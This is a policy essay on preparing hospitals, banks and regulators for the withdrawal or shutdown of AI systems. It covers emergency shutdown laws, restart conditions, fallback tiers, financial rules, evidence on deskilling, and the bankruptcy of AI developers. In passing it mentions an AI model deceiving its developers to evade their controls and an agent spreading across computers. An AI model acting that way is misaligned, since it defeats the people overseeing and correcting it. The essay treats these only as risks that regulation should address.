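American bank regulators must generally close a bank once its capital falls to a set level. No AI law sets an equivalent threshold, and developers hold most of the evidence. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report critical incidents, including a model deceiving them to get around their controls, but neither state specifies what the office receiving the report should do with it.

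The two shutdown proposals also require different evidence. The American Secretary would have to find that an incident has already occurred, which may be too late if an agent is spreading through other computers. The British minister could act on a reasonable belief about a risk, which allows earlier orders but also more mistaken ones. To limit the harm from mistakes, Perez proposes that an emergency order state its reasons and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary.

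The AI Kill Switch Act mentions continuity of service. When writing the rules for developers, the Secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require a graduated set of responses, including moving operations that rely on the model to a backup or an older version.

But the Secretary could consider the backup requirement and then leave it out, and the bill does not list it among the steps an emergency order may include. The requirement would also fall on the developer, which can offer customers an older model, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5, but cannot teach a hospital's staff to schedule operations by hand. Existing American rules require hospitals, banks and electricity companies to plan for emergencies, but Perez found none that requires them to be able to provide their services without AI.

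The British amendment goes furthest on restarting. Before a data centre could reopen, its operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The American bill would keep a restart possible by making the company preserve the model's weights and its records of what the system did. Neither that bill nor the EU AI Act specifies who could allow a restart or on what evidence. An FTC deletion order rules out a restart because it requires the company to delete the model.

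Anthropic and the government worked out the conditions for Fable 5's return while customers waited 19 days. Perez wants every emergency order to state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. Without that information, a hospital that has lost its software cannot tell whether to wait a week or start looking for a replacement.

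## Deploying AI in critical services so that it can be withdrawn

A hospital or bank cannot stop an official or a developer from switching off an AI system it uses, but it can prepare for that day. The preparation takes eight steps, each with a precedent:

1. List the critical functions and every AI system behind them, including AI inside purchased software. Banks do this for their living wills, whereas the Pentagon began only after ordering Anthropic's removal.
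2. Sort the AI uses by whether the service can run without them. Some Pentagon staff could go back to Excel, but the Post Office found no substitute for Horizon.
3. Set the longest interruption the public could tolerate. The FDIC works to a deadline of Monday morning.
4. Keep a fallback, and people who can run it. Andersen's clients had four similar firms to turn to.
5. Keep data, instructions and interfaces in a form that a second supplier can use. Equal access made it just as easy for telephone customers to change long-distance carrier.
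6. Name the person who decides on withdrawal and the events that trigger it. For American banks, the trigger is a set level of capital.
7. Rehearse withdrawal on the live service. In 2023 officials set aside bank closure plans that nobody had ever carried out.
8. Set aside the money in advance. Rural American carriers were slow to remove Huawei equipment while Congress was covering only about 40% of the cost.

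Contracts with AI suppliers should also have a fixed end date, because LIBOR's users did little to replace it until it had one. Most of these steps are easiest at the start, while the old way of working still exists.

### Which uses the service can do without

In *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposes a way to do the sorting. Shelby argues that AI rules mostly concern whether a system is safe, fair and well documented. A system can meet all these standards and still be impossible to do without. In financial firms, one department typically checks models for errors and bias while another plans for disruption, and the two rarely share a list of systems.

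Shelby rates each AI use by its importance to a critical service and by what the firm could do if it lost the AI. A use is "substitutable" if another model or supplier could take over with acceptable time and effort. It is "degradable" if the service could continue in a reduced form or without AI, for example by hand. It is "irreducible" if neither is possible.

| Tier | AI use | What the firm should do |
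|---|---|---|
| 1 | Important and irreducible | Tell the board, get assurances from the supplier, plan an exit and work to create a fallback |
| 2 | Important, but degradable or substitutable | Set a limit for running without the AI, and rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Unimportant and irreducible | Contain it, and check that nobody starts using it for something important |
| 4 | Unimportant and substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring |

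Shelby gives the example of an AI assistant that answers customers' first questions. It belongs in Tier 2 as long as the firm has a staffed contact centre that could take the calls. Shelby's rule is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". If managers cut the contact centre because the assistant works well, the use moves towards Tier 1 without anyone having decided to take that risk.

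Tier 2 covers both firms that could switch to a second AI supplier and firms that could work without AI. A firm should record which applies, because only the ability to work without AI would help if every strong model stopped at once. Shelby proposes the tiers and illustrates them with invented examples, so nobody yet knows how consistently firms would apply them.

### How long, how wrong and who decides

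British financial firms must already set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption it could suffer before causing intolerable harm. A firm could allow an hour for card payments and two weeks for new loan applications. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the public a defined minimum service during an AI interruption, such as being able to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. A fallback that only had to meet this minimum would cost less than one that matched the normal service.

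Shelby adds a limit on errors, because an AI system can get worse while it is still running. Suppose a lender starts attracting a new type of customer. Its credit model still scores every application on time and its dashboards show no problems, but its decisions become less and less accurate. The lender needs to decide in advance how many errors count as a failure, and to detect errors by mixing cases with known answers into the daily work. Shelby acknowledges that this is harder when an outside supplier owns the model and can change it without notice.

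A hospital could name a senior manager, with a deputy on call, to decide when to withdraw the system, and list the triggers: a legal order, an outage longer than the limit, too many errors on the test cases, or signs that the supplier is running out of money. Once a trigger occurs, the hospital should withdraw the system unless the manager writes down a reason to keep it running. The hospital should also specify in its plan who can restore the system and on what evidence, because the laws on stopping AI mostly don't specify this.

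### Moving to a second supplier

Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between a firm's applications and the AI model, so that engineers can replace the model without rewriting every application. This solves only part of the problem, because instructions written for one model may not work on another, as the Pentagon and GPT-4o's users found.

A firm therefore also needs a collection of past cases with the right answers, so that it can test a new model in days. It should store that collection, its instructions and its records outside the supplier's systems. Perez recommends keeping offline copies of essential records where an AI agent cannot alter them, and testing that staff can restore them. Continuously sending a small share of the work to a second supplier would show whether the switch works. One drawback of staying able to switch is that the firm gives up features that only one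 supplier offers.

### What financial regulators require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025 and covers AI that supports a financial service, like other technology. *Chapter V*, the articles on suppliers as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires firms to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the supplier failing or its service getting worse. Firms must document and test their exit plans, and identify another supplier or a way to bring the work in-house. They must also be able to end a contract for certain reasons, including evidence that the supplier manages its risks badly.

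DORA also requires contracts for these functions to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves. That would help a bank in a dispute with its AI supplier. It would not have helped with Fable 5, because Anthropic was under a government order to stop, and it would help little if a supplier could not pay its staff.

Britain regulates some suppliers directly. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that relying on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). In July 2026 the Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four "critical third parties". Oversight began on 13 July, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced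 by Treasury* (2026). Regulators can now require these companies to test how they would cope with severe disruption, report incidents in stages, assess themselves and accept reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026). The companies must also prepare to end a service in an orderly way and return customers' data.

A bank still needs its own plans under this oversight. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) tells firms to keep testing their response to disruption and to check their exit arrangements. The first list includes no specialist AI developer, though the companies on it sell access to AI models through their cloud services. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) reports that Parliament's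 Treasury Committee had asked the Treasury in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

Both sets of rules cover only finance. A hospital can copy them, but they do not oblige it to.

### Whether people keep the skills a fallback needs

A manual fallback depends on staff who can still do the work. The best-known evidence that AI erodes their skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, doctors performed colonoscopies with or without the AI depending on the date.

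*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

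The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried and the mix of patients may have changed.

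Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI switched on, which is also below the original 28.4%, though that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. This is a further reason for doubt, because if AI had only weakened unassisted skills, doctors using it should have found adenomas at least as often as before. Something else, such as the workload, may have lowered both figures. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because they compared it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened.

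A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 29.7% before AI and 30.0% after the researchers took it away. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI, but did not keep a significant gain afterwards. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven had gained experience since the first, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

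The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did the study's examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore fade once the AI is gone. Even a temporary loss would matter if staff had to take over from AI, because they would perform worst in the first days after it was withdrawn.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skills in only one study, the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but it studied only six doctors. None of this research covers people who have relied on AI for a decade or who never learned to work without it.

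### A model of irreversible dependence

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict the long run with equations. H is human skill and D is the share of work that people hand to AI, both between 0 and 1. Skill changes over time according to:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which happens only on work people still do themselves and is faster for those who already have some skill. The second part is forgetting, which increases as people delegate more. α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε, a small constant (0.01), lets people who have lost all their skill relearn. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own and when others around them delegate.

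In simulations, people kept more than 80% of their skill while the AI's capability, K, was below 0.80, on a scale where 1 matches a human expert. Skill dropped steeply around a K of 0.85 and settled at about 0.16 when K was 0.90. Making people do a fifth of their work without AI raised that final skill level to 0.305. In a separate simulation, skill rose from 0.127 to 0.346 when failures made the AI unavailable a quarter of the time.

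| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Skills decline when people delegate | One measurement in each of four fields, including the Polish study | Some support, but the Norwegian trial found no lasting loss |
| Skill collapses when AI reaches about 85% of expert ability | Simulation | Untested |
| Lost skill is practically impossible to recover | The equations | Untested |
| Doing 20% of work without AI preserves 92% more skill | Simulation | Untested |
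| Regular AI failures can make skill 2.7 times higher | Simulation | Untested |

Park and colleagues say that the threshold is a hypothesis, and that current evidence supports the rates of decline but not the sudden collapse. Their own equation also supports irreversibility less strongly than they suggest. If the AI disappears, D becomes 0 and forgetting stops. Skill then climbs from zero to half its maximum in about 4.6/α, because each gain speeds up further learning. That could take months or centuries depending on α, the speed of learning, which they estimated from national school mathematics scores. Hospital staff who retrain full-time would probably learn much faster.

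The Polish figures also conflict with the idea that a modest amount of practice is enough. The doctors did about 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, far more than one in five, and their detection rate still fell. Either the fall had another cause or practice protects skills less well than it did in the simulations. A hospital should therefore measure how well staff perform without AI rather than assume that a practice quota works.

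### A bank's system for spotting suspicious payments

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to spot suspicious payments and stops making certain kinds of payment if it cannot check them (Shelby uses a similar example). If the bank scrapped its old rule-based software when it bought the AI system, the AI system belongs in Tier 1.

A fallback could be a simpler set of rules, such as holding any large payment to a new recipient, and enough trained staff to review the held payments. Holding a payment before it becomes final also gives staff time to correct a mistake. Perez recommends this protection for irreversible actions by AI agents. The bank could use the rules for one region's payments for a day each month. The AI would keep scoring those payments in the background so that staff could see what the rules had missed.

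Suppose that withdrawing the AI would stop the service for 60 days without a fallback and 5 days with one, that each day costs £2 million, and that the chance of a withdrawal is 2% a year. The fallback is then worth, on average:

(60 − 5) × £2 million × 0.02 = £2.2 million a year

The bank should be willing to spend up to that amount each year on keeping the rules current and the staff trained. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

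| Change to the example | Calculation | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 × £2m × 2% | £2.2m |
| Chance of withdrawal is 0.5% | 55 × £2m × 0.5% | £0.55m |
| Chance of withdrawal is 5% | 55 × £2m × 5% | £5.5m |
| A replacement takes 20 days | 15 × £2m × 2% | £0.6m |
| Each lost day costs £500,000 | 55 × £0.5m × 2% | £0.55m |
| The fallback works only half the time | 55 × £2m × 2% × ½ | £1.1m |
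| Missed fraud and false alarms cost £400,000 a day while the fallback runs | 55 × £1.6m × 2% | £1.76m |

The chance of withdrawal is the hardest number to estimate. A 2% chance each year means one withdrawal every fifty years on average, but the American government acted against Anthropic's models twice in 2026. Both cases also suggest that interruptions would be shorter, because customers could move to other models. If the chance were 10% a year and a withdrawal lasted 19 days, as it did for Fable 5, the fallback would be worth £2.8 million a year (14 × £2 million × 10%).

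An average also doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A withdrawal would cost the bank £120 million without the fallback and £10 million with it. A small bank that could not survive a £120 million loss should pay more than £2.2 million a year to avoid it, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

The calculation also omits what happens when many firms share one supplier. If three banks used different suppliers and each had an independent 2% chance of losing its system in a given year, all three would lose theirs in the same year once in 125,000 years on average, compared with once in fifty if they shared a supplier. Each bank's average direct loss might be the same in both cases, but with a shared supplier, customers could not switch to another of the three banks, and all three would need the same engineers and the same replacement. If that doubled the interruption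 to 120 days and raised the daily cost to £3 million, the fallback would be worth £6.9 million a year to each bank.

Even that figure covers only the banks' own losses. A bank does not count the losses of a shop that cannot pay its suppliers, so a bank that acts sensibly for itself will still spend too little on a fallback. Regulators can correct this by deciding themselves how much interruption is tolerable for services that many outsiders depend on.

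### If the supplier goes bankrupt

An AI developer can also fail because it runs out of money. Large models need expensive processors and electricity, so someone has to pay every day to keep a failed developer's service running. Lenders could cover those costs during bankruptcy, but no authority can take over an AI developer the way the FDIC takes over a bank.

If an AI developer went bankrupt, a cloud company already hosting its models might keep running them if its contract allowed it. A competitor might buy the models and then shut them down to win over the customers. Most hospitals and banks buy access to a model over the internet and have no copy of it, so they would probably have a claim for money but no right to the service. Customers that run openly published models on their own machines would lose updates and support but could keep working.

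Regulators could borrow two ideas from banking. Developers whose models support critical functions could set aside enough cash to run those models for, say, 90 days while customers moved elsewhere. They could also deposit the models' weights and operating software with a third party, which would release them to a named hosting company if the developer failed. But depositing a powerful model's weights creates another copy that someone could steal, and the hosting company would have to maintain the model's safeguards as well as the servers. For most customers, 90 days of funded operation and a tested second supplier would be more useful than the deposit.

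Even if every customer could switch, a government could feel forced to rescue an AI developer for its lenders' sake. A letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites estimates that technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion on data centres by 2028 and fund only about $1.4 trillion of it themselves. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and disclose little, were expected to supply $800 billion. Banks, insurers and pension funds would share any losses.

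The letter also describes how the companies depend on one another. The chipmaker Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents out computing power. OpenAI agreed to pay CoreWeave $22 billion for computing power and received $350 million of CoreWeave's shares. Nvidia promised to pay for capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. If one of them failed, the others could lose a customer, a supplier and an investment at once. A bank's second AI supplier might then be in trouble at the same time as its first.

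The senators wanted regulators to investigate, so they had reason to present the danger strongly. They also relied on 2025 revenue figures. AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly since then, but so have their spending commitments.

A developer may benefit from looking too big to fail even if no rescue comes. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that the impression reassures investors and discourages politicians from withdrawing support. In late 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might "backstop" the company's investments. Sam Altman backed away from the idea, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a bailout.

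Leicht doubts that a bailout would happen, because AI companies employ few people, voters dislike them, and other firms could reuse their data centres and staff. That reuse could limit the damage to the economy, but it would not protect a hospital that uses the failed company's model. Creditors would want to rent the processors to whoever paid most, which might mean switching the hospital's model off. A government that wanted to protect patients without rescuing investors could pay for the 90 days of operation and let the company fail.

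Fallbacks in hospitals and banks would make it easier for officials to close an AI developer, because no one could then tell them that patients would suffer. Fallbacks would not solve the problem of the developer's lenders, which requires supervisors to know who holds the debt and lenders to believe they will bear the losses.

### Cost, delay and paperwork

Companies object that fallbacks are expensive. Some are, and in the payments example a bank could reasonably decide against one if it could find a replacement quickly or if a lost day cost little. Shelby's tiers limit most of the expense to the important uses. A bank that pays for a fallback still has higher costs than a competitor that does not, which is a good reason to impose the same rule on both.

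Fallbacks can also slow adoption, and people may be worse off while they wait for a useful system. A firm that keeps its old system running beside the AI need not wait long, and it needs that period anyway to compare the two. Rehearsals without AI, however, can harm patients for as long as they continue. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 7.6 more patients per hundred with AI than before it. If they worked without AI one day in five, they would find polyps in about 1.5 fewer patients per hundred than if they used it every day. A hospital could reduce that harm by using recorded examinations for some of the practice, or by having an experienced colleague watch. Experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so their practice days would do patients little harm.

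The complaint about paperwork has the most evidence behind it, given how little officials used the living wills in 2023. A firm can write that staff will take over by hand without checking whether enough of them remain or know how to do the work. Regulators can make this harder by asking for fewer documents and more measurements of how long the last withdrawal took, how many errors staff made, and how much of the minimum service they delivered. Regulators should also set the dates of some rehearsals at short notice, because a firm that chooses its own date is likely to pick a quiet day when its best people are working.
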